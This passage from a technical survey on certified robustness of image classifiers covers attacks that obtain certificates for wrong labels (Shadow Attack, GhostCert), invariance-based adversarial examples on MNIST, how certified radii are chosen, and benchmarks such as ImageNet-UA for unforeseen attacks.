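| x2 | 0.50 | [0.45, 0.55] |
| h1 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| h2 | 0.30 | [0.20, 0.40] |
| score | −0.25 | [−0.35, −0.15] |

Every possible score around the altered picture is negative, so the verifier certifies the wrong class. The network is more robust here than around the original. It keeps predicting the wrong class up to a radius of 0.125, compared with 0.0875 for the right class around the original.

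Mirroring alone would also have changed the label, but the wrong class would have had a radius of only 0.025, too small for a certificate at ε = 0.05. Darkening the picture moves it further from the boundary, into a region where the network consistently gives the wrong answer.

Two balls with certificates for different classes can't overlap, because a point in both would have two classes. The distance between the original and the altered picture must therefore be at least the sum of the two radii. In this example the distance is 0.3 in max norm, and the radii add up to 0.2125. An attacker who wants a large certificate for a wrong label must make a large change in the certified norm, though people may still find the change hard to see.

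### Three penalties instead of a norm limit

The Shadow Attack is a version of PGD with penalties in place of the ball. In its general form, it looks for the change δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λc·C(δ) − λtv·TV(δ) − λs·Dissim(δ)

L measures how well the attack is doing, and the attacker chooses the three weights λ. The penalties are:

- TV, or total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ and is large when the change is rough or speckled.
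- C, which grows with the average size of the change in each colour channel and discourages large shifts in overall colour or brightness.
- Dissim, which grows when red, green and blue change by different amounts at the same pixel. If it is zero, the attack only makes pixels lighter or darker.

The attack's penalties can distinguish between changes that are equal under a norm limit. For example, in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 values), one change could add 0.05 to every value, and another could add and subtract 0.05 in a chequerboard pattern. Both have a max norm of 0.05, an ℓ2 norm of about 19.4, and the same C and Dissim. But TV is zero for the uniform change, while all neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1 in the chequerboard, so the attack penalises the chequerboard much more. The uniform change makes the picture about 13 brightness levels lighter, which few people would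 mind, but its ℓ2 norm is many times larger than the usual certified radii.

C penalizes large changes, and in one set of experiments it is the ℓ2 norm of δ. But it sets no fixed limit, so the attack can make a large change whenever the gain in L exceeds the penalty.

The choice of L depends on the type of certificate. Randomised smoothing gives a large radius when nearly all noisy copies of an image get the same label. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore made 400 noisy copies of each altered image and adjusted δ to make the classifier give all of them the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, they tried every wrong class and kept the best result. They ran 300 steps of gradient descent in the main experiments, although ten were enough on CIFAR-10.

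They also tested a version of the attack that makes the same change to all three colour channels, so Dissim is always zero.

### Certified radii under randomised smoothing

Among test images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the version of the attack with separate colour channels produced a wrong label every time, and the version with identical channels did so on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified ℓ2 radius of the natural images with that of the attacked images. The certificates in the last column are for wrong labels.

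| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On average, the attacked images have larger radii than the natural ones for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that they have larger radii for the various models and noise levels. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the attacked ImageNet images have radii almost 40% smaller than the natural ones. At σ = 0.25, the averages differ by only 0.01, while the radii of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.109. The attack may have done worse on ImageNet because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes. A search over all 999 wrong classes might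 have found larger radii, but it would have taken far more computation.

Requiring a minimum radius to filter out attacks could, on CIFAR-10, reject a larger share of natural images than of attacked ones. At σ = 0.12, the radii of the attacked images have a standard deviation of only 0.005, compared with 0.056 for the natural images. These figures imply that a minimum of 0.2 would reject roughly half or more of the natural images and accept at least nine-tenths of the attacked ones. On ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, a minimum radius would probably remove more attacked images than natural ones, but not all of them.

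Training on adversarial examples reduced the difference on CIFAR-10 but did not eliminate it. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a smoothed classifier (σ = 0.5) that other researchers had trained this way. The natural images' average certified radius was 0.60 instead of 0.47, but the attacked images' average was still higher, at 0.65.

### Networks trained for interval bounds

Ghiasi and colleagues then attacked networks with max-norm certificates, using nine small and eight large CIFAR-10 networks for each of two radii. These networks were trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with the tighter linear bounds of CROWN. For L, the attack used the worst-case loss from the networks' training, but aimed it at a wrong class. This moves the image to a point where the interval bounds prove the wrong label.

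The results use two measures that are easy to confuse:

- Robust error applies to natural images. It is the share that the network either mislabels or labels correctly without a certificate.
- Attack error applies to attacked images. It is the share on which the attack fails, either because the network still gives the correct label or because the wrong label has no certificate.

A low attack error is therefore bad for the defender. Subtracting each measure from 100% gives the share of images certified with the correct label or with a wrong one, depending on the measure. The figures are percentages averaged over the networks.

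| Max-norm radius | Networks | Robust error | Natural images with a certified correct label | Attack error | Attacked images with a certified wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 57.55 | 42.45 | 53.89 | 46.11 |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 53.90 | 46.10 | 49.77 | 50.23 |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 72.15 | 27.85 | 66.94 | 33.06 |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 71.17 | 28.83 | 67.32 | 32.68 |

In every row, the attack obtained certificates for wrong labels more often than the networks obtained certificates for correct labels on natural images.

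For the radius of 2/255, the share of attacked images with a certified wrong label is roughly 15% in the preprint's text, but its table implies 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones. The 15% can't refer to an unusually resistant network, because the highest attack error in the table at this radius is 65.74%, which still means a certified wrong label on 34% of images. The table is more detailed, and its figures are probably the right ones. Even 15% would show that the attack works on max-norm certificates.

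When Ghiasi and colleagues aimed only for a wrong label, without the special loss, the attack errors were about 50% higher on average. If that increase applied evenly, the attack would get certified wrong labels on only about a fifth to a quarter of images at 2/255 and on almost none at 8/255. An attacker who doesn't know about the certificate will therefore often fail to get one.

These percentages are valid only if the altered pictures keep their true labels. Ghiasi and colleagues show example pictures but do not report asking people to label them. The weight on roughness was 0.000009 in the CROWN-IBP experiments and 0.3 in the smoothing experiments. The two losses have different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but we can't judge how natural the CROWN-IBP pictures looked from the smoothing examples.

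### Smaller changes, larger certificates

The Shadow Attack was designed to make large changes to a picture. In 2026, Vo, Haq and colleagues showed in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that much smaller changes are often enough against randomised smoothing. Their attack, GhostCert, brings back a fixed ℓ2 limit, which they varied from 2 to 10. It changes only the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier. It finds these parts by combining a map of influential pixels with a segmentation model that outlines the objects in the picture, so the changes tend to end at natural edges.

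In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of ℓ2 norm 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of norm 4. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, a change of norm 4 would move each value by less than three of the 256 brightness levels. GhostCert concentrates the change in certain regions, so it moves some values further. But the calculation shows that these certified balls are small compared with changes people can see.

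Vo and colleagues used 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each network and noise level. One target was a smoothed ensemble of three networks, which usually has larger certified radii than a single network. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert changed the label on nearly 100% of pictures, while the Shadow Attack never exceeded about 40%. When the attack had to make the ensemble give a wrong label chosen in advance, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

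DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy, was the most effective defence tested. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert still succeeded against it on 30% to 100% of pictures, depending on the ℓ2 limit. In tests where any wrong label counted, the attack succeeded if the smoothed classifier gave a wrong label, whatever the certified radius. At σ = 1.0, the ensemble's certified radii were smaller for wrong labels than for the original pictures, so a strict minimum radius would have excluded some of the wrong labels.

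Failed attacks can also disrupt a system. Under GhostCert's attacks towards a chosen label, with an ℓ2 limit of 2, a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of pictures. Abstaining is safe if a person can take over, but it is a failure if the system has to act.

The evidence that people don't notice these changes is limited. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of attacked pictures and asked which looked more natural. The workers chose GhostCert's pictures over the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the limit. This doesn't show that people would take GhostCert's pictures for unaltered photographs.

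### What a certificate reveals about the image it comes with

*Et Tu Certifications* argues that calling a classifier certified can create a false sense of security, because a certificate cannot show whether somebody has already tampered with the input. The verifier computes the label and the radius from the pixel values of x̂, so it gives the same result whether those values came from an unaltered photograph or from an altered picture of something else. Faster computers or tighter bounds would not change this.

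The argument shows that checking certificates can't identify every altered image, but not that attackers can easily make altered images that receive certificates. That depends on whether the classifier has large regions where it consistently mislabels pictures that people would label correctly. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert provide evidence of such regions in particular networks.

*Et Tu Certifications* also argues that certificates help attackers find better adversarial examples. An attacker who knows the certified radius can start the search further out, because no smaller change will work. An operator who publishes the radius with each prediction gives attackers this information, but an attacker with a copy of the network, as in the experiments by Ghiasi and colleagues and by Vo and colleagues, could calculate it anyway.

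Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both write that the certificates remain correct, and warn only against treating them as evidence that the label is right. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, an attacker limited to changes of at most ε can't get a certificate of radius ε for a wrong label. The Shadow Attack succeeds because it changes the image by more than ε.

This reply is correct, but it depends on the change being no larger than ε and on the classifier being right about the original. The system can't check either condition from the received image. Sometimes there is good reason to believe that the change is small. For example, rounding an image to 256 brightness levels moves each value by at most half a level, so a certificate at 2/255 rules out any effect of rounding on the label. It gives the same protection if an attacker can influence only the rounding.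 But someone who edits an image file can make changes larger than 2/255, and certified defences are usually designed to stop that kind of attacker.

The original label is also often wrong, even without an attacker. Zargarbashi and colleagues used randomised smoothing on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14. The method certified 70.06% of images, but its certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels, was 56.08%. About 14% of the images therefore had a certificate for a wrong label, so an operator who treated a certificate as a sign of correctness would be wrong for one in five of the certified images.

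Mangal and colleagues argue that a model should at least be robust in a norm ball before it is used where security matters, and they see certification as a way to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. The Shadow Attack doesn't undermine the minimum requirement, since a network without certificates would be no safer against it. But certification ends the cycle only inside the ball. Outside it, the ensemble resisted most Shadow Attacks, and then GhostCert defeated the ensemble at low noise. Mangal and colleagues also note that few practitioners had adopted certified defences by 2023, so these attacks mainly threaten a procedure that researchers recommend but few people use.

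### Cheaper certificates in service

Randomised smoothing is hard to use more widely partly because a system must run the network about 2,000 times for every image it receives. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this computation by replacing most of the certificates with a quick check, such as whether the network is confident enough. They use a set of unlabelled images to choose how strict the check must be.

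The method guarantees that, on average, the system will approve at most a chosen share (5% in the ImageNet experiment) of future inputs whose prediction an attacker has changed, but it gives up the guarantee for each individual image. In that experiment, the check approved 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificates. It needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, with 50 to choose the label and one for the check. When the system also calculated the full certificate for each image that failed the check, it approved 72.35% of images with an average of 829 runs.

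The new guarantee still covers only changes inside the chosen ball, so it doesn't rule out the Shadow Attack. It also requires the original images to resemble the examples used to set the check. An attacker who finds an image on which the quick check fails and submits it repeatedly could exceed the 5% without making any change larger than ε. A full certificate would still protect against this attacker if the classifier labels the original image correctly.

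## Why a larger ball is not the answer: certified digits that change class

Most of the attacks so far succeed because the altered picture lies outside the certified ball, so an obvious remedy is to certify a larger ball. On MNIST, doing so seemed to lower certified accuracy only a little. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, the method used to train the max-norm networks that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked. The table shows the paper's best certified accuracy at each radius, in per cent.

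| Dataset | Max-norm radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.8 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.9 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.0 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 23.2 |

Quadrupling the radius on MNIST lowered certified accuracy by only ten percentage points. A radius of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 102 brightness levels, about 13 times the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

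The radius has an upper limit of 0.5. Changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so two pictures of different classes can't both have certificates for their correct labels at that radius. But the ball is already too large at much smaller radii, because it contains pictures that people would put in another class.

### The true label changes and the prediction does not

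A ball that includes pictures of another class can contain invariance-based adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so that their true label changes but the classifier's prediction doesn't, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards, from its final layer to the picture. Only 1,000 of the values in that layer are class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one picture with the ignored values of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A gradient-based attack produced similar pictures for an ordinary network. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes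 another method for finding pictures that look nearly identical to one photograph but keep the prediction and confidence of a different one.

These attacks may change the picture by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a limit, which makes the idea relevant to certificates. For an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, their definition requires an altered image x* such that:

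- f(x*) = f(x)
- people assign x* to a different class from x, and not merely to "unrecognisable"
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Without the limit, the attack would be trivial, because someone attacking a picture of an 8 could submit any unaltered digit that the network misreads as an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives an extreme example. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust to ordinary attacks at any radius, but every picture of another class is an invariance-based example.

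Their other example is more realistic. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white already, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect the result, and the classifier is very robust in max norm. But with a limit of 0.4 per pixel, an attacker can add a horizontal bar of brightness 0.4 to the top of a 1 and fade the original stroke to 0.6. People would see a 7 with a slightly darker bar, but the classifier turns the bar black and the stroke white, so it still classifies the image as a 1.

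### Making the digits and asking people

Tramèr and colleagues automated this kind of change. Their program compared each of 100 random MNIST test images with training images of other classes. It could rotate the training images by up to 20°, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. The researchers assumed that none of this changes which digit an image shows. The program then chose the transformed image closest to the original and moved the original's pixels towards it as far as ε allowed. For the max-norm attack, the researchers also restricted which digits each original could be changed into, because some pairs gave more convincing results. For example, a 1 could become only a 4 or a 7.

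They also wrote an ℓ0 version, which changes only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. It finds the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 between the original and the aligned image, groups them into clusters, and tries changing different combinations of clusters. A generative model then picks the candidate that looks most like a real digit of the new class. In one example, changing a single cluster turned an 8 into a 3. Successful changes affected 25.9 pixels on average.

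The researchers also made examples by hand. They built an image editor that enforces the limit on how much each pixel can change, and one researcher used it to alter 50 random test digits until each looked like a different digit.

Because none of these methods uses a neural network's predictions, the researchers could collect human labels once and test many networks on the same pictures. They asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label that differed from the original. The judges were reliable on unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

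| Attack | Share of digits whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| Max norm 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Max norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Max norm 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Max norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The large difference between the last two rows suggests that the automated attack misses many label changes that are possible at 0.4. The jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-made digits is probably due to contrast. At 0.3, an attacker can draw new strokes with a brightness of 0.3 and fade old ones to 0.7, so the old strokes still stand out. At 0.4, the new strokes can reach 0.4 and the old ones can fade to 0.6, which halves the difference in brightness.

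### The certified network on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained and certified at ε = 0.4. For 87% of MNIST test images, a proof guarantees that the network gives everything in the ball the original image's correct label.

On the 100 automated examples at this radius, including those that had not changed the label people gave, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human judges on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

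The proof is correct, and so is the 87% if it means only that the prediction stays constant. But if the ball around a certified image contains an invariance-based example, the proof guarantees that the network will get that example wrong. The Shadow Attack had to leave the ball around the original image to get a wrong label certified, whereas the altered digit stays inside it, so the original certificate already covers the wrong answer. A tighter verifier or a more robust network would not help, because the perturbation set wrongly includes images that belong to a different class.

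Networks without certificates had the same problem. The next table shows how often, in per cent, they agreed with people on the automated max-norm examples that had changed the human label. Binary-ABS is a published defence that converts its input to black and white.

| Network | Examples at 0.3 | Examples at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 0 | 8 |

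Binary-ABS kept 60% accuracy against ordinary max-norm attacks at 0.4, but scored only 8% here. The undefended network did best on both sets, though it was wrong about half the time or more. The sets are small, and the examples at 0.4 lie outside the ball for which the second network was trained. However, a separate experiment showed the same pattern. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on max-norm attacks of increasing size, agreement with people fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended one.

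Choosing a smaller ball does not fully solve the problem, because the training can still cause mistakes outside the certified ball even when every picture inside it is correctly labelled. Even a network trained with radius 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

### How a network can be certified and ignore the digit

A network can pass the usual tests at 0.4 even though the ball contains other digits, because the tests don't include those digits. MNIST images are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so none of them looks like a faded 1 with a grey bar on top. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in this dataset but have little to do with how people read digits. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue that a digit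 is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it.

They also constructed an artificial task that shows the problem exactly. In simplified form, each input has two features:

- The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label.
- The second is +1 or −1. In general it is almost unrelated to the true label, but in the cleaned-up dataset the two nearly always agree.

A classifier that uses only the sign of the second feature is accurate on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its prediction, so it has a valid certificate at ε = 0.99. But an attacker can raise the first feature from −0.5 to +0.01, a change of 0.51, without changing the second. This changes the true label but not the prediction. A classifier that used the first feature would classify both inputs correctly, but it couldn't be certified at 0.99.

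One remedy is to make the misleading features less useful during training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted slightly, then changed within a max-norm ball. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method at the time improved robustness to invariance-based examples without reducing robustness to ordinary ones.

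### Too small in one direction and too large in another

We can picture all possible images as points on a sheet of paper. Moving left or right changes the brightness, and moving up or down changes the strokes. The 3s fill a long horizontal band, and the 5s lie directly above it. The image x is a 3 that lies one centimetre below the upper edge of the band and ten centimetres from each end.

A circle of radius 1 cm around x contains only 3s, but it leaves 9 cm of the band uncovered on each side, where an attacker can look for a 3 that the network misclassifies. A circle of radius 3 cm still leaves 7 cm uncovered on each side, and it also includes some 5s at the top. A classifier certified on this circle must label those 5s as 3s. Any circle around x that covers the whole band also covers many 5s.

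Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable picture of another class. In the drawing, ε*(x) is 1 cm. If the certified radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains no pictures of another class but misses harmless changes larger than the radius, and if the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains invariance-based examples. No single radius avoids both problems when some harmless change is larger than ε*(x).

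The same mismatch occurs in photographs. One change in the paper, with an ℓ2 norm of 19, replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Random noise with the same norm is invisible. The brightness shift of 0.38 that randomised smoothing could cover in the earlier example has an ℓ2 norm of about 149 but leaves the object unchanged. An ℓ2 ball around the goldfinch would need a radius nearly eight times the norm of the pineapple change to include this shift.

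### A perfect distance would already be a perfect classifier

If norms measure similarity badly, a defender might look for a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever x₁ has the same true label as x and x₂ does not.

The max norm is a poor measure of whether two images show the same digit. Shifting a digit by one pixel can produce an image at distance 1 that still shows the same digit, while the hand-made images of other digits are only 0.4 away.

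The paper proves that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right, by showing how to get either one from the other.

With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one labelled example of each digit, a₀ to a₉, to classify every digit image correctly. It gives each new image x the label of the nearest example. If x is a 3, only a₃ shares its class, so alignment guarantees that a₃ is the nearest. The same argument works for every other digit.

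Suppose we have a perfect classifier f and define d(x, x') as 0 if f(x) = f(x') and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, because two images of the same class are at distance 0 and two images of different classes are at distance 1.

A defender with an aligned distance would therefore not need a verifier, because they could already classify every image correctly. But the result concerns only perfect alignment over all images. A certificate for rotations can do without an aligned distance because it needs only a set of images that all keep their class, and this set can leave out most of the class. The lemma also doesn't rule out distances that are imperfect but better than a norm, such as the perceptual distances that some researchers use in training.

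### Choosing a radius for photographs

The main experiment used only MNIST, and its radii are unusually large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could be made robust at such radii. Most certificates for photographs use radii between 1/255 and 8/255, so the 88% figure is not direct evidence about them. The question for photographs is how far the radius can grow before labels start to change.

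Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are by calculating the smallest max-norm distance between training images with different labels. If images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, the balls of radius r around them can overlap only at their edges. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can then be correct and robust at radius r on all of this data. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a two-layer network that achieves this with certificates, in effect by finding the nearest stored example.

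| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual radius, according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

(Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes. Its figure leaves out a few duplicate or very noisy images.)

At a radius of 0.4, the balls around the closest pair of MNIST training images from different classes overlap, so no classifier can have certificates for the correct labels of both. Half the distance between classes is not a safe radius either. On MNIST, that is 0.369, but a radius of 0.3 was enough to change people's labels for about a quarter of the hand-made digits. On CIFAR-10, it is about 27/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. The distance between classes is measured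 only on images in the dataset, but the ball also contains images that are not in the dataset.

Class separation isn't a good guide to the training radius either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training at less than a fifth of the radius based on class separation, while the best radius on a two-dimensional toy dataset was about twice the one based on class separation. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) explains one drawback of a larger ball. Certified training gives every point in the ball the label of its centre. Where classes lie close together, this can raise the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, which limits certified accuracy regardless of the training method.

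Even perturbations within a radius of 8/255 can change the class of some small photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy at this radius under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The team judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%.

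Most of the 727 images were ambiguous. For 39% of them, about 280 images or nearly 3% of the test set, the network and most of the human raters gave the same new label, which the benchmark counts as an error. A network with a correct certificate at 8/255 for the original image would have to keep the old label, so the altered image would be an invariance-based example for it. The estimate is rough because it depends on three raters who all worked on the project, but it shows that the usual radius is not entirely safe. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score to 79.49%.

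Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an adversarially trained network to design changes to ImageNet pictures with an ℓ2 norm of up to 30. They showed people the changed pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular new animal, people chose it about 60% of the time. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and neither did changes designed with an ordinary network. The smoothing certificates described earlier reach ℓ2 radii of at most a few units, so their radii could grow several times larger before they covered changes of this size.

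Another approach is to choose a radius at which people can't see the change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers spotted most altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. The paper treats this as a reason to focus on smaller radii. But visible changes also matter if they keep the true label, as tinting the photographs did.

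A defender could also choose a different radius for each image, since ε*(x) varies. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two methods, max-margin adversarial training and customised adversarial training, that adapt the radius to each training example to improve the network. To keep the radius below ε*(x), the defender would have to ask people about altered versions of each image to find out where their answers change.

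### Invariance in larger models

Recent tests of models that handle images and text often measure the two kinds of error separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model's score for an image and its caption changes when the caption is paraphrased, and how often the correct caption scores higher than one with a changed object, colour or number. *PARC* (2025) found that such models cope better with reworded prompts than with changes that alter the correct answer. These tests check for predictions that stay the same when they should change, though they don't use norm balls or certificates.

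In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many independent directions are covered by the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, the set covered about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of one class covered about 10. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the set covered over 135,000 of 150,528 directions, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

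Nearly all the images they sampled from these sets look like noise to people. People wouldn't assign these images to any class, so they are not invariance-based examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them. Across the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared, greater robustness at 8/255 went with fewer directions, down to about 250 for the most robust. Robust training at this radius seems to make networks less likely to classify random noise as a cat, whereas robust training on MNIST made them more likely to keep the same label when an image really had changed from one digit to another. These results are compatible because the noise images can come from anywhere in the input space, while the MNIST images are close to a real digit.

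## Tests and defences for attacks nobody specified

The defences described so far work for changes specified in advance. A network trained to resist one kind of change may also resist others. Researchers test this by training a network on one kind of attack, then measuring its accuracy against kinds not used in training.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on five kinds of attack and tested every network against all five, using full-size pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. Three of the attacks limit how much the pixels change, measured in max norm, ℓ2 or ℓ1. The elastic attack warps the picture smoothly, like that of Xiao and colleagues, but with a fixed limit. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to describe small blocks of a picture,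 and limits the largest change to any of them. With six or seven sizes of each kind, there were 32 attacks. Each one targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label could do more damage.

Training on strong elastic warps, of size 4 and above, generally raised accuracy against warps of those sizes but lowered it against the other four kinds of attack.

Training on ℓ2 attacks carried over better to other attacks than training on max-norm attacks. The ℓ2 networks were slightly less accurate against max-norm attacks and more accurate against all the others. This held across the whole range of training radii that helped. However, the largest ℓ2 training radius was about 19 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), several times larger than the radii that smoothing certificates reach.

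The choice of sizes can easily distort such a comparison. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately picking unequal ranges that made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. They recommend starting each attack's range where adversarial training restores almost normal accuracy, and ending it where accuracy drops substantially even with such training or where the pictures confuse people. They were not sure that their elastic attack found the worst warps, so the networks may be less robust to warping than they seemed.

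### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

Some of the same researchers then built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. In its first version, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, defined an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer doesn't know and that keeps the true label. They held out six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, artificial fog, artificial snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. A network's score against one attack was

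A model's score against an attack is 100 times the sum of its accuracies at six attack sizes, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on that attack achieved at those sizes.

A score of 100 therefore means that the network is as robust as networks trained for that attack. An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Max-norm training at a radius of 4/255 raised the average to 42.3. Increasing the radius to 32/255 raised the score against max-norm attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six attacks to 31.8. The best ℓ2 network averaged 50.7.

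The latest version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised in 2023), has a larger set of attacks and a simpler score. It offers 19 attacks, of which eight form the main test. JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor noise remain. The four new ones are:

- Wood, which lays a pattern of concentric rings over the picture.
- Glitch, which greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bands and shifts the colour channels within each band.
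- Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel, which makes parts of the picture blocky.

All of them follow one recipe. A fixed function A draws the altered picture from the original x and a list of settings δ, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The attacker uses PGD to find the most damaging settings within a norm limit, so the perturbation set is

{A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

This has the same form as the verification competition's problems that use a generative model. Once somebody publishes an attack in this form, a defender can at least try to certify a network against it.

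Each attack comes in three strengths, and the main results use the medium one. To check that pictures at this strength keep their true labels, Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each picture and took the majority answer. The answers were correct for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception. Only 80.2% of its pictures were labelled correctly, and people called another 16% corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the networks' errors on Glitch are not clear mistakes.

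The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The table shows ImageNet results in per cent. The last column is the accuracy against the attack that worked best on each network.

| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | Max norm 4/255 | UA2 | Most damaging of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | max norm 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
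| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, radius 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base | max norm 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
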